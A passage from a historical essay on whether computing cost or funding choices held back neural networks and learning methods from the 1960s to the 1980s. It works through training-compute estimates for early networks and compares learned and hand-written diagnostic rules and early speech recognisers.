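| Alvey (Britain) | 1983 | $500 million over about five years | $100 million |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | 1984 | $1.5 billion over five years | $300 million |
| DARPA's neural network programme | 1989 | $33 million over 28 months | $14 million |

The first four budgets also paid for chips, software engineering and other computer research, so only part of the money went to symbolic AI. Neither Garvey nor Haigh divides the totals between symbolic work and neural networks, but neural networks probably received a tiny share at first. In its own 1988 study, which Olazaran quotes, DARPA acknowledged that it had largely abandoned neural networks for symbolic processing. ESPRIT's two neural network projects began only in 1989 or 1990. One of Alvey's main themes was "intelligent knowledge-based systems", which mostly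 meant expert systems and related work.

Strategic Computing was partly a bet on computing power. War on the Rocks describes it as an attempt to advance chips, computer architecture and AI software together. According to Haigh, DARPA assumed that expert systems, language programs and vision programs would be ready for large-scale use once the hardware improved. Speech recognition made good progress, but most of the other projects disappointed.

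The programme's result suggests that symbolic AI needed something other than more computing power, but the programme was too badly run to be a clean test. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) counted at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on it. After about 1990, according to *Computer technology*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme disappeared into a government initiative on supercomputers and networks.

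The other programmes also disappointed their sponsors. The Fifth Generation project built parallel computers for logic programming, but few people outside the project used them. Alvey brought British companies and universities together on research but did not create an industry that could compete with Japan's.

DARPA returned to neural networks in 1988. Widrow directed a study that led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, or $49 million a year. The trade paper EE Times put DARPA's spending on AI at $500 million over the previous ten years, so the proposal would have given networks about as much each year as AI had received. DARPA approved $14 million a year. One of the programme's three goals was to compare networks with symbolic AI and other conventional methods. A senior DARPA official called the programme a gamble on the belief that large networks would do well on large problems,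 and admitted that the theory was not good enough to support that belief.

DARPA expected its first projects to start in the middle of 1989, but the neural network revival was well under way by then. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT counted researchers from the abstracts of papers and found that the community had grown from 200 to 1,200 people between 1986 and 1988. Once researchers had a published method and affordable computers, they did not wait for a large programme, which is hard to explain if a lack of such programmes had held them back.

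### Exclusion, or a reasonable bet?

Neural network research survived the 1970s mostly outside AI. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and James Anderson in the United States studied memories that can recall a whole pattern from part of it, and others modelled how connections form in the brain. When Rappa and Debackere surveyed 700 neural network researchers in 1990, 34% had come from electrical engineering, 19% from the physical sciences and only 18% from computer science. Most of them had joined in the late 1980s, so the survey is better evidence of who took part in the revival than of who kept the subject alive. Still, people in other departments could do useful work on networks when AI laboratories had no interest in them, which suggests that the subject was unwelcome in AI rather than a dead end.

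Europe offers a rough test of ARPA's influence, because the agency did not dominate funding there and neural network research stayed relatively strong. If ARPA's preferences had been the main obstacle, European researchers should have pulled well ahead. They made progress on memory and brain models, but the 1986 revival began in California, although Hinton, who was part of it, had trained in Edinburgh. Some European researchers, including Hinton on his shared machine at Edinburgh, also had very little computing power. Computing may therefore have been a bigger obstacle in Europe than in the United States, even though ARPA had less influence there.

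Funding and computing are hard to separate because laboratories got their computers through grants, and the people who most wanted to train networks were short of computers. Had machines been a thousand times cheaper, Rosen could have bought one in 1960 and Fleck's barrier would hardly have existed. But cheap machines would not have changed minds at MIT or Stanford, whose computers were already fast enough by the 1970s for a small demonstration of backpropagation. Most researchers with good computers wanted to work on something other than neural networks.

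An unprejudiced sponsor might well have made ARPA's choice in 1966. Symbolic programs ran on the computers that laboratories already had and could produce results by the end of a grant, whereas Minos was still misreading slides it had been shown 75 times. Putting so little money into neural networks for the next twenty years is harder to defend. ARPA could have supported a small neural network group at ONR's rate of $50,000 a year, which was one-fortieth of a single $2 million contract.

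## Could the neural networks of 1989 have been trained in the 1970s?

Even if ARPA had funded a small neural network group and someone in it had worked out backpropagation by 1975, the group would still have needed a computer that could train a network big enough to do something useful. Programs from the late 1980s and early 1990s that read handwritten digits, pronounced English and played backgammon provide an estimate of how much computing that took.

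### The cost of a digit reader

LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, described a network that read digits from ZIP codes on mail. They trained it at AT&T Bell Laboratories on 7,291 16-by-16-pixel images and tested it on another 2,007. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt the program in 2022, believes it was the first real-world application of a network trained end to end with backpropagation.

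The network had only 9,760 adjustable weights because many of its connections shared weights. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, a companion paper by the same group, describes the idea in a similar network. Each unit in the first layer takes input from a patch of 5 by 5 points. The 576 units in a sheet all use the same 26 weights, so they detect the same feature, such as a short diagonal stroke, all over the image. This built some human knowledge about shapes into the network, and the group thought no network could generalise well without such knowledge.

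OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gives a simple rule for counting the operations in a training run. By Karpathy's count, the digit reader needs about 64,000 multiply-adds to process one image. A multiply-add is two operations, and the forward and backward passes together take three times the work of the forward pass. The program went through its 7,291 images 23 times, which makes 167,693 presentations:

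167,693 × 64,000 × 2 × 3 ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations

That takes about 7.5 days at 0.1 MFLOPS and less than two hours at 10 MFLOPS. The PDP-10 processor of 1975, which ran Dongarra's test at 0.27 MFLOPS, would have needed 2.8 days.

The real program was slower than this. It took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation, though at the machine's benchmark speed of 1.1 MFLOPS it should have finished in about 16 hours. The Lisp simulator and the group's use of a more elaborate way of adjusting the weights than plain gradient descent may account for some of the difference. If the PDP-10 had been equally inefficient, it would have needed about 12 days.

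Memory was a smaller problem. The 7,291 training images have 256 points each, or about 1.9 million in all. At one byte per point, that is more than a PDP-10 program could normally address, and it would almost have filled the two-megabyte disk Hinton remembers from Edinburgh. But the program would have needed only one image at a time. The PDP-10 would have spent at least 1.4 seconds on each, and a tape drive could easily have delivered the next 256 bytes in that time. The weights, their corrections and the outputs of the units would have taken up less than a tenth of the program's address space.

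Getting the images would have been harder. The digits came from envelopes that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Contractors for the Postal Service had scanned the envelopes, found the ZIP codes and separated the digits. Le Cun and colleagues called some of these steps very hard tasks. A group in 1975 would have had to do this work or pay for it, though it could have made the work easier by asking people to write single digits in boxes.

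### NETtalk on a computer of 1978

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained NETtalk, a network that converted letters into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. DEC's commercial product, DECtalk, did the same job with hand-written rules and a look-up table of common and irregular words. NETtalk took seven letters at a time as input and predicted the sound of the middle one, then moved along one letter. It had 80 units in its middle layer and 18,629 weights.

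The training text was 1,024 words of a child's speech, in both ordinary and phonetic spelling. After 50 passes the network got 95% of the phonemes right, and 78% in the next 439 words from the same child. In another experiment, a network with 120 middle units learned the 1,000 most common English words and then scored 77% on a dictionary of 20,012 words. Five passes through the dictionary itself raised this to 90%.

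If the words in the first experiment averaged five letters, training NETtalk took 256,000 presentations and about 2.9 × 10¹⁰ operations, less than half as many as the digit reader needed. Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported that a VAX-11/780 with a floating-point unit trained a network of 10,000 weights at about two letters a second. This is about 120,000 operations a second, close to Dongarra's 0.14 MFLOPS for the same machine. At this rate, training would have taken 2.8 days, which agrees with the researchers' "few days".

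A laboratory that bought a VAX in 1978 could therefore have trained NETtalk nine years before the paper appeared. Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues (1988) report in *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed* that the original program ran on a Ridge 32, a machine of roughly the same class. They measured it at 50,000 connections a second, two and a half times the VAX's rate.

Pomerleau and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon wrote a much faster version of NETtalk for Warp, a ten-processor computer that cost about $350,000. It ran at 17 million connections a second. The rule of six operations per connection would give 102 MFLOPS, slightly above Warp's theoretical peak of 100. That figure is too high because the program doesn't need to pass errors back to the input letters, so most of its connections need only four operations. The estimate of the computation needed to train NETtalk is therefore somewhat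 high too.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg also trained a version with no middle layer, which got 82% of the phonemes right on the 1,000 common words, compared with 98% for the best network with a middle layer. The method was not new, since Widrow's group had been training single layers of weights by gradient descent since about 1960. Training the version's roughly 5,500 weights for 30 passes would have taken about a day and a half on a 1967 PDP-10. A talking program that got almost a fifth of its sounds wrong would not have replaced hand-written rules, but it would have been a striking demonstration of learning. Neither the price of computing nor the lack of backpropagation explains why nobody built it earlier.

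### Backgammon and a dollar per MFLOPS

TD-Gammon, by Gerald Tesauro of IBM, needed far more computing. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, set out to discover whether an algorithm of Rich Sutton's could train networks on complex problems, with backgammon as the test. The network looks at a position and estimates the chance of winning. Suppose that it estimates 0.60 and then, one move later, 0.70. The later estimate is usually better informed, so the program changes each weight to bring the earlier one closer to it. In its simplest form the rule is

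change in weight = learning rate × (0.70 − 0.60) × slope

where the slope is the effect of that weight on the earlier estimate, which backpropagation calculates. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the later estimate. The program played both sides, so it produced its own examples and needed no collection of games by experts. Tech Monitor reported that it ran on an IBM RS/6000 workstation and learned to beat experts.

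Yuxi Liu estimates that the training took about 2 × 10¹³ operations, some 300 times as many as the digit reader needed. The table shows how long each program would have taken on older machines if it had the whole computer to itself and ran at the speed measured in Dongarra's test.

| Machine | Speed (MFLOPS) | NETtalk | Digit reader | TD-Gammon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC 6600 supercomputer (mid-1960s) | 0.48 | 17 hours | 37 hours | 16 months |
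| PDP-10 with KA10 processor (1967) | 0.040 | 8 days | 19 days | 16 years |
| IBM 370/168 mainframe (early 1970s) | 1.2 | 7 hours | 15 hours | 6 months |
| PDP-10 with KL10 processor (1975) | 0.27 | 29 hours | 2.8 days | 2.3 years |
| Cray-1S supercomputer (tested 1983) | 12 | 40 minutes | 1.5 hours | 19 days |

The IBM mainframe was slightly faster than the Sun workstation that trained the digit reader about 15 years later. Computers fast enough to train it therefore existed throughout the 1970s, but they were large, expensive and already in use for other work. TD-Gammon, however, would take 231 days to train at 1 MFLOPS, so only a supercomputer could have trained it in less than a few months.

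Liu is more optimistic, and argued in an online discussion of his history of the perceptron that networks of this size were within reach in the 1960s. He assumed that a dollar bought 1 MFLOPS in 1970, and concluded that $10,000 of hardware could train TD-Gammon in about a day. That conclusion contradicts his assumption, under which $10,000 would buy 10,000 MFLOPS, enough to finish in 33 minutes.

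The price is also far too low. A million-dollar PDP-10 of 1967 ran at 0.04 MFLOPS, or $25 million per MFLOPS. A $10,000 share of that machine would buy 400 operations a second, and training TD-Gammon at that speed would take about 1,600 years. With the processor of 1975, it would still take 235 years.

Liu also made an estimate for a special-purpose machine that stored its weights in magnetic cores, like Minos at SRI. If 10,000 weights each changed 10,000 times a second, the machine would perform 10⁸ operations a second and finish training in a little over two days. This would avoid the price of a general-purpose computer, but every weight would need its own circuits for multiplying and for passing errors back, and Minos never had such circuits.

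A computer engineer in the same discussion objected that such circuits would have been unavoidably expensive. Early computers were affordable because they reused one small arithmetic unit. A payroll program needs each employee's record only once per run, whereas a network uses all its weights for every answer. This is a good argument against special hardware, and against large networks on any hardware, but it matters much less for NETtalk or the digit reader on an ordinary computer, since their weights fit in main memory. The engineer also doubted that anyone would have paid for the results, and thought an early digit reader would have saved the post office only a little money.

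So Liu is right about the smaller networks, at least for laboratories with a good computer, and wrong about training TD-Gammon on a small budget.

### What better methods and more data would have added

Karpathy's reproduction helps separate the effect of computing power from the effects of ideas and data. The original images have probably been lost, so he took digits from MNIST, a larger and later collection, and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels. He also had to guess some details that the 1989 paper left out. His copy made 82 errors on 2,007 test images, compared with 102 for the original, so the substitute images may have been a little easier. He then added newer methods one at a time.

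| Version | Training images | Passes | Test errors (out of 2,007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original of 1989 | 7,291 | 23 | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 23 | 82 |
| Newer measure of error | 7,291 | 23 | 87 |
| Also a newer way of adjusting weights | 7,291 | 23 | 72 |
| Also randomly shifted images | 7,291 | 60 | 43 |
| Also dropout and rectified units | 7,291 | 80 | 32 |
| Copy with more images and old methods | 50,000 | 100 | 54 |
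| More images and newer methods | 50,000 | no figure | 24 |

The biggest gain came from shifting each training image by up to one pixel in a random direction, which gives the network more varied examples to learn from. Dropout, which switches off some units at random during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them, produced most of the improvement in the last step. Karpathy found that rectified units made little difference by themselves. Differences of a few errors could be due to chance, and he chose his improvements by looking at the test results, so the final scores slightly overstate how well the network performs.

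The new methods cut the errors by about 60% on the same images with a network of about the same size. They needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken the Sun workstation nearly 12 days instead of three. Training the original version for longer did not improve it substantially. For this network and these images, faster machines would therefore have helped little without better methods, and two of the most useful methods were simple enough for someone to have tried in 1989.

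Karpathy presents the result of 54 errors as the effect of more data alone, but the run also took much more computing. Its 100 passes through 50,000 images made five million presentations, 30 times as many as in the original run, and would have taken about three months on the Sun. The extra images were necessary, since more passes through the old ones had not helped, but a laboratory in 1989 could hardly have used them all without a faster computer.

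After these changes, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He tried several other modern techniques without much success, and many inventions since 1989 matter only in much larger networks. He concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually need a bigger computer to make further progress.

### One run or a hundred

The training time of 12 days assumes that one program has a million-dollar computer to itself. Moravec thought each user of a shared PDP-10 got a tenth of the machine. At that share, one run of the digit reader would take four months, and a researcher could try three designs a year. A researcher with their own Sun could try about 120. If a PDP-10 lasted five years, 12 days of its time cost about $6,700, so the $50,000 a year that ONR could offer would have paid for seven runs if none of it went to salaries.

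Researchers could have used less computing by developing their methods on smaller problems, as LeCun did when he compared network designs on simple images of digits before he turned to ZIP codes. But this works only if small problems are a good guide to large ones. LeCun and colleagues found that their network learned real digits much faster than small artificial problems had led them to expect, so someone who had seen only the small problems might have given up on the large one.

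People who trained networks in the 1980s complained about slow machines. Sejnowski and Rosenberg said that their computers limited them to small networks, and that this was one reason for looking at only seven letters at a time. With 11 letters, NETtalk reached 97.5% on the common words instead of 95%. Pomerleau and colleagues wrote that slow simulators had hampered attempts to scale up learning. Witbrock and Zagha (1989), who wrote a simulator for an experimental IBM machine with 566 processors, said that such work needed "huge computational resources". People who built fast simulators had a reason to stress the need for them, but Pomerleau and colleagues also needed theirs to train a network to steer a van from camera and laser images. The network had 105,084 connections and went through about 50,000 simulated road images 40 times, which took three and a half hours on Warp and would have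 taken seven weeks at the speed of the Ridge.

Researchers seem to have become willing to wait longer for their programs. OpenAI estimates that the computation used to train well-known learning systems doubled about every two years between 1959 and 2012, with little slowdown during the AI winters. Its figures for older systems are accurate only to within a factor of ten. At that rate, computation grew roughly 30,000-fold over the first 30 years. If Moravec is right that AI laboratories' computers barely got faster in those decades, much of the growth must have come from longer runs. Some of the computing power for larger experiments was therefore available before anyone used it.

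In the late 1970s, the price of computing limited how many experiments people could do with small networks more than it limited which ones they could train. They could have trained a useful network, but being limited to fewer experiments was a serious handicap for a field that still had to discover its methods.

General vision required far more computation. OpenAI estimates that training AlexNet, the network that Hinton's students trained on ImageNet in 2012, took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, seven million times as many as the digit reader. The PDP-10 of 1975 would have needed 55,000 years. A machine a thousand times as fast could have trained the digit reader in less than 20 minutes, even at the original program's efficiency, and TD-Gammon in about 21 hours, but AlexNet would still have taken 55 years.

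## Learning from examples on the computers that ran expert systems

Training a neural network took days on the computers of the 1970s, but some other ways of learning from examples took seconds. Two groups tried these faster methods on diagnosis, one with surgical patients in Leeds and the other with soybean plants in Illinois, and both found that knowledge extracted from past cases did better than knowledge that experts supplied. If the cost of computing had forced researchers to write rules by hand, these methods should have done worse than expert knowledge on the same machines.

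### Abdominal pain in Leeds

In 1971 Tim de Dombal and his colleagues at the University of Leeds tested a diagnostic program on 304 emergency patients at the city's General Infirmary. All had abdominal pain that had started within the previous week. A registrar, a mid-ranking surgeon, took each patient's history and examined them. The program used these data to calculate a probability for each of seven diagnoses. The researchers did not show the surgeons the program's results. They then compared the program's and the surgeons' diagnoses with the final one, which in most cases came from an operation.

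| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Program | 279 of 304 (91.8%) |
| Most senior clinician to see the patient | 242 of 304 (79.6%) |
| Registrars | 77.0% |
| House surgeons (the most junior, 266 patients) | 72.2% |

The program's 25 errors include eight patients whose condition was not among the seven diagnoses and two whose data the clinicians could not agree on. The senior clinicians had an advantage because they often saw a patient hours after the registrar, when the signs had become clearer. They were not an unusually weak group, since clinicians' accuracy in earlier studies was 40% to 73%, according to *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance*, a later paper on the same problem.

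Surgeons who followed the program would have operated unnecessarily on six patients with non-specific pain, pain for which nobody found a cause. The real surgeons did so more than 20 times, and they also kept six patients with appendicitis waiting for over eight hours.

The method was Bayes' rule, which combines how common a disease is with how often patients who have it show each symptom. Of the 304 patients, 85 had appendicitis and 149 had non-specific pain. Take only these two diagnoses, and suppose that pain moving to the lower right occurs in 60% of appendicitis patients and 15% of the others. Suppose that loss of appetite has the same two frequencies. For a patient with both symptoms, the rule gives

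appendicitis: 85 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 30.6

non-specific pain: 149 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 3.4

probability of appendicitis = 30.6 / (30.6 + 3.4) = 90%

This program learned just by counting how many past patients with each disease had each symptom. With seven possible diagnoses and 40 symptoms, diagnosing a patient would take 280 multiplications, which a PDP-10 from 1967 could do in less than a hundredth of a second.

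Some researchers at the time wanted clinicians to estimate the frequencies, which would have made large surveys of patients unnecessary. According to Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, the Leeds group tested this by replacing the counts in its program with clinicians' estimates, and the program performed significantly worse. Both versions used the same arithmetic, so computing power cannot explain the difference.

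That result shows that experienced clinicians can be poor judges of the numbers behind their own decisions. It is relevant to Mycin, whose developers had preferred physicians' judgements to Bayesian analysis. It does not prove them wrong, since a certainty factor is not a frequency and Mycin did well against specialists.

### Soybean rules from a pathologist and from a program

Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky published the best-known comparison of learned and hand-written rules in 1980. Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist, described how he diagnosed soybean diseases, and they turned his descriptions into rules. They also gave a learning program, AQ11, a table of 290 diagnosed plants with 35 observations about each, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves. AQ11 starts with one plant that has a given disease and searches for a combination of observations that fits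 it and no plant with a different disease. It repeats this until its rules cover every plant with that disease.

Both sets of rules then diagnosed 340 other plants, which had 15 diseases between them. Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, report these results:

| | Rules from the expert | Rules learned from examples |
|---|---|---|
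| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among the alternatives listed | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |

The expert's rules nearly always listed the right disease but often ranked another one above it. Ranking diseases correctly depends on weighting each symptom correctly, and clinicians' poor estimates of those weights had also caused errors in the Leeds program.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes a 1976 version of the study with 376 test plants, in which the expert's rules scored 83% and the learned rules over 99%. Jacobsen, the expert, then improved his rules to 93% with the computer's help, but eventually adopted the program's rules for his own use. Donald Michie, who ran an AI laboratory in Edinburgh, was promoting learning tools of this kind, but even in his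 version the expert closed most of the gap.

The data may also contain errors. In 1991 Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham could not reproduce the scores of the expert's rules, even for simple rules. She concluded that the public files differ from the originals, in notes that Bloedorn passed on to the archive that distributed the data (*Soybean data explanation*, 1992). In 144 cases a plant's stem was recorded as both normal and fallen over, probably because somebody had swapped the codes for yes and no. Correcting this made little difference to her results.

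Edwards also found that, for one leaf disease, the expert's rule required normal or high rainfall while the learned rule required normal or low rainfall. She could not tell whether the expert or the data were wrong. If the data were wrong, the program would have learned the error from the training plants and gained marks for repeating it on the test plants, while an expert who knew the disease would have lost marks.

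The learned rules' high score is easier to believe because a different learning program later reached 97.1% with the same split of 290 training and 340 test cases, according to the notes to the *Large Soybean Database* (1988).

### How ID3 chooses a question

Ross Quinlan, a computer scientist from Sydney, wrote the most commercially influential learning program. In 1978 he was visiting Stanford, where Michie had set a class a difficult problem about chess endgames. Quinlan solved it with ID3, an extension of an algorithm that the psychologist Earl Hunt had published in the 1960s. ID3 produces a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to either another question or a decision.

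To choose a question, ID3 measures how uncertain the answer is before and after. If a fraction p of the examples belongs to one of two classes, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose a table lists eight plants, four with disease A and four with disease B. Then p = 0.5 and H = 1 bit. Three of the plants have mouldy seeds, and all three have disease A. Of the five without mould, one has A and four have B. The uncertainty is zero in the mouldy group and 0.722 bits in the other, so the average afterwards is

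(3/8) × 0 + (5/8) × 0.722 = 0.451 bits

Asking about mould therefore gains 1 − 0.451 = 0.549 bits. Suppose asking about yellow halos on the leaves split the plants into two groups of four, one with three cases of A and the other with one. Each group would have an uncertainty of 0.811 bits, so the question would gain only 0.189 bits. ID3 puts the mould question first, then repeats the calculation for the five plants still in a mixed group.

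Michie's laboratory extended ID3 to handle numbers, and his company sold a version called Expert-Ease for the IBM Personal Computer. Bloomfield's *Capturing expertise by rule induction* reports that Expert-Ease could take up to about 300 examples with 31 attributes each. Counting through a table of that size takes 9,300 steps for each level of the tree. At ten instructions per step, a tree with ten levels would need about a million instructions, or one second on a 1 MIPS computer. Training LeCun's digit reader took about 64,000 times as many instructions.

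Bloomfield was sceptical that such tools would remove the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. He argued that if experts cannot state their rules, there is little reason to trust them to pick representative examples or the right attributes. He gave Expert-Ease ten points on a grid and asked it to learn which ones lay on the line Y = X. The program divided the grid into rectangles and never found the rule. By the formula above, asking whether X is greater than 5 gains only 0.02 bits on his ten points. Asking whether X equals Y would gain all 0.97 bits, but nobody had supplied that question as an attribute.

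Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, answered that a hand-written rule has the same limit, because it too can use only the terms available. They cited the soybean study as proof that an expert can supply good examples while giving poorer rules. The study is evidence for this, but it covers only one subject, in which the plants' attributes are plainly visible.

### GASOIL, BMT and the labour of writing rules

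Advocates of learning also claimed that it saved labour. The figures usually quoted concern two systems that companies built with tools of the ID3 family. GASOIL, which helped British Petroleum design equipment for separating oil from gas, reportedly had 2,800 rules and took one person-year. BMT, which selected fire-protection equipment for buildings, reportedly had more than 30,000 rules and took nine person-years. The same comparisons give 180 person-years for XCON's 8,000 rules and 100 person-years for Mycin's 400.

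Taken at face value, the figures mean that GASOIL's builders produced rules more than 60 times as fast as XCON's builders did. These figures circulated mainly among people close to the sellers of the tools, and there are good reasons to discount the ratio. McDermott wrote his prototype of XCON at about 1,000 rules a year, roughly a third of GASOIL's rate. XCON's total includes years of extending the program for new products, and Mycin's includes the research that invented the method. A "rule" in a learned system is often a single branch of a decision tree, which may do less than a rule a person wrote.

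Bratko and Michie say that in many cases induction was far faster, more economical and more accurate than interviews. For industrial evidence they cite a 1986 conference paper available from BP, whose staff used the technology. They also disclose that Michie was a director of Intelligent Terminals, the company that sold Expert-Ease. Induction plausibly saves labour, since experts find it easier to judge cases than to state rules, but a threefold saving is easier to defend than a sixtyfold one.

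### Why physicians and engineers still wanted rules

Both studies depended on a table of past cases, and many tasks had no such table. DEC could not have learned how to configure a new computer from old orders, because no old order contained the new components. An expert can make up examples, as Michie recommended, but for a machine nobody has built yet, the expert has to work them out from the manuals anyway. XCON also had to fit a whole order's components together, whereas a diagnosis is one label from a short list.

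Rare diseases were hard for a similar reason. The Leeds researchers studied a common complaint, yet they saw only four patients with diverticular disease in 11 months. At that rate, one surgical unit would need about 23 years to collect 100 cases. Mycin's developers wanted to cover unusual infections, and they could get a usable rule from a textbook or a specialist for an organism that a hospital might see once in several years.

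Physicians also wanted to know why a program had reached its conclusion, and Mycin could list the rules it had used. Michie required such explanations before he would call a program an expert system, however good its decisions were. De Dombal's program did not meet that definition, which helps explain why its success did little to change what AI researchers worked on.

Learned rules were readable but were not always good explanations. Michalski and colleagues print a rule for purple seed stain that has two alternative sets of conditions. The second set is normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size, with no condition about the colour purple. Those conditions may be enough to tell the disease from the 14 others in the table, but a farmer would learn little about purple seed stain from them.

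The usual technical complaint about the Bayesian programs was that they treated symptoms as independent. If, in the worked example, loss of appetite occurs in exactly the patients whose pain has moved, the second symptom adds no information. The correct probability is then 51 / (51 + 22.4) = 70%, but the program would give 90%. Gammerman and Thatcher, in *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, later dropped this assumption in their work with hospital records of abdominal pain. The complaint was no reason to prefer Mycin, whose formula for combining rules had the same weakness, although careful rule writers could avoid the problem by putting related symptoms in the same rule. The Leeds program beat surgeons despite the assumption, and Wardle and Wardle's review of the field, *Computer Aided Diagnosis* (1978), concluded that Bayesian models were likely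 to give the best results.

Few hospitals used the program regularly, even though diagnoses became more accurate where it was tested. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tested it on small computers at eight centres, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. Hasman reports that accuracy rose from 45% to 65% and that the rate of unnecessary operations halved. Some of this gain may have come from the structured form on which doctors recorded their findings, which seemed to improve their own diagnoses too. Using the program, however, took a doctor about five minutes per patient, or more than an hour and a half a day for a doctor with 20 patients. Moving it to another hospital also meant retraining staff, because doctors in different places used the same terms differently.

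### Diagnosis and the rest of AI

The price of computing did not force anyone to write rules by hand for narrow diagnosis. In the break-even comparison between a learner and a rule base, the learner needed so few operations that its computing cost almost nothing, even in 1971. The cost of the examples and the preferences of the people who would use the result still mattered. Researchers who had a table of cases and still chose rules must have had other reasons, such as a wish for explanations or the habits of a field that regarded counting symptoms as statistics.

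This conclusion is harder to extend to broader problems. *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant*, which describes a program for all of internal medicine, points out that nobody had successfully adapted a program for a limited domain to more general use. It names both de Dombal's work and Mycin's on meningitis, so the limit applied to both learned and hand-written knowledge. Hasman adds that attempts to extend the Leeds program to other abdominal complaints failed.

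People had also done much of the work before either learning program started. Michalski's group chose observations that a grower could make without a microscope. The Leeds researchers checked which questions different clinicians answered in the same way, and dropped or redefined the rest. Each column in the table reflected expert knowledge, and the programs only had to learn how to combine them.

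No such table exists for a photograph or a recording of speech. The brightness of one point in a picture reveals almost nothing about what the picture shows, so asking about it would gain close to zero bits, and counting how often that point is dark in pictures of cats would help little more. A program first has to combine thousands of these values into something informative. In the 1970s a person could design the combinations by hand or a program could try to learn them, but learning them needed far more computing.

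## What speech and chess researchers did with more computing power

Speech researchers had a working alternative to hand-written rules by the mid-1970s, and a few of them had far more computing power than the 1 MIPS Moravec considers typical of AI. Chess programmers also had unusual machines. If expensive computing kept everyone else writing rules, these two groups should have been the first to adopt general methods. They were, but some adopted them before they had the faster computers.

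### Choosing the likeliest words

The approach that eventually won in speech recognition treats a sentence as a message that has passed through a noisy channel. The program receives the sound A and looks for the words W that most probably produced it. By Bayes' rule, P(W|A) = P(A|W)P(W)/P(A). Since P(A) is the same for every candidate, the program can ignore it and choose the W that maximises

P(A|W) × P(W)

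The first factor is how likely the sound is if the speaker said those words. The second is how likely anyone is to say them. Suppose the program has to decide between "send mail" and "send nail", and the speaker has a cold:

send mail: 0.02 × 0.0001 = 2 × 10⁻⁶

send nail: 0.03 × 0.000001 = 3 × 10⁻⁸

The sound alone favours "nail", but people say "send mail" so much more often that it wins by about 67 to 1.

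A hidden Markov model supplies the first factor. It represents a word as a chain of states, roughly one for each sound, and cuts the recording into slices of 10 milliseconds. At each slice the model either stays in its state or moves to the next, and each state has its own probabilities of producing various noises. The states are hidden because the program observes only the noises. Take the first two sounds of "mail", and suppose the model stays put with probability 0.9 and moves on with probability 0.1. The "m" state produces a hum 80% of the time and a vowel 20% of the time, while the "ay" state produces a hum 30% of the time and a vowel 70%. If the program hears hum, hum, vowel, the model could have taken two routes:

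m, m, ay: 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.8) × (0.1 × 0.7) = 0.040

m, ay, ay: 0.8 × (0.1 × 0.3) × (0.9 × 0.7) = 0.015

The better route also shows where one sound ended and the next began. A whole sentence has too many routes to list, so at each slice the program keeps only the best route into each state. It can drop the others because a worse route into the same state can never turn out better later. The work therefore grows in proportion to the length of the recording and the number of connections between states.

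### Hearsay and DRAGON on the same PDP-10

In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell set the targets for a five-year ARPA programme on speech. A program had to handle a 1,000-word vocabulary in connected speech from many speakers, and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. Raj Reddy led the work at Carnegie Mellon. Reddy wrote in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that the targets allowed about 300 million instructions for each second of speech, assuming a 100 MIPS computer.

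Reddy's group demonstrated its first system, Hearsay-I, in 1972. It had separate modules for acoustics, grammar and meaning. One module proposed a word, the others rated it, and the program extended the partial sentence with the best rating so far. When the system was interpreting spoken chess moves, the meaning module could use the position on the board to reject moves that made no sense. The method's weakness was that a badly pronounced word early on could permanently lead the program away from the right sentence.

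James Baker, a graduate student in the same department, built DRAGON on the hidden Markov approach. He merged the grammar, the dictionary and the sounds into one network of states, and the program searched every path through it. His thesis, *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (1975), compared the two systems on 102 sentences by one speaker. The times are seconds of PDP-10 processor time per second of speech.

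| Task | Vocabulary | Words right, Hearsay-I | Words right, DRAGON | Time, Hearsay-I | Time, DRAGON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess moves | 24 | 69% | 94% | 14 | 48 |
| Medical interview | 66 | 49% | 88% | 9 | 67 |
| Desk calculator | 37 | 53% | 63% | 16 | 83 |
| News retrieval | 28 | 74% | 84% | 11 | 55 |
| Speech analysis | 194 | 33% | 84% | 44 | 174 |

DRAGON got 83% of the words right, compared with 55% for Hearsay-I, and every word right in 49% of the sentences, compared with 31% for Hearsay-I. It took three to seven times as long as Hearsay-I.

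The comparison was somewhat unfair to Hearsay-I. The researchers had switched off its meaning module because DRAGON had none, and they had never developed Hearsay-I for the speech-analysis task, where it did worst. But they had developed it for the desk calculator and news tasks, which DRAGON's training sentences did not cover, and DRAGON still led by ten percentage points on each.

Reddy reports that when the group trained Hearsay-I carefully for chess, it got 7% of the words wrong and needed about 2 million instructions for each second of speech. DRAGON got 6% wrong and needed about 14 million. On this small task, hand-written knowledge and careful training for chess replaced about six-sevenths of the computation.

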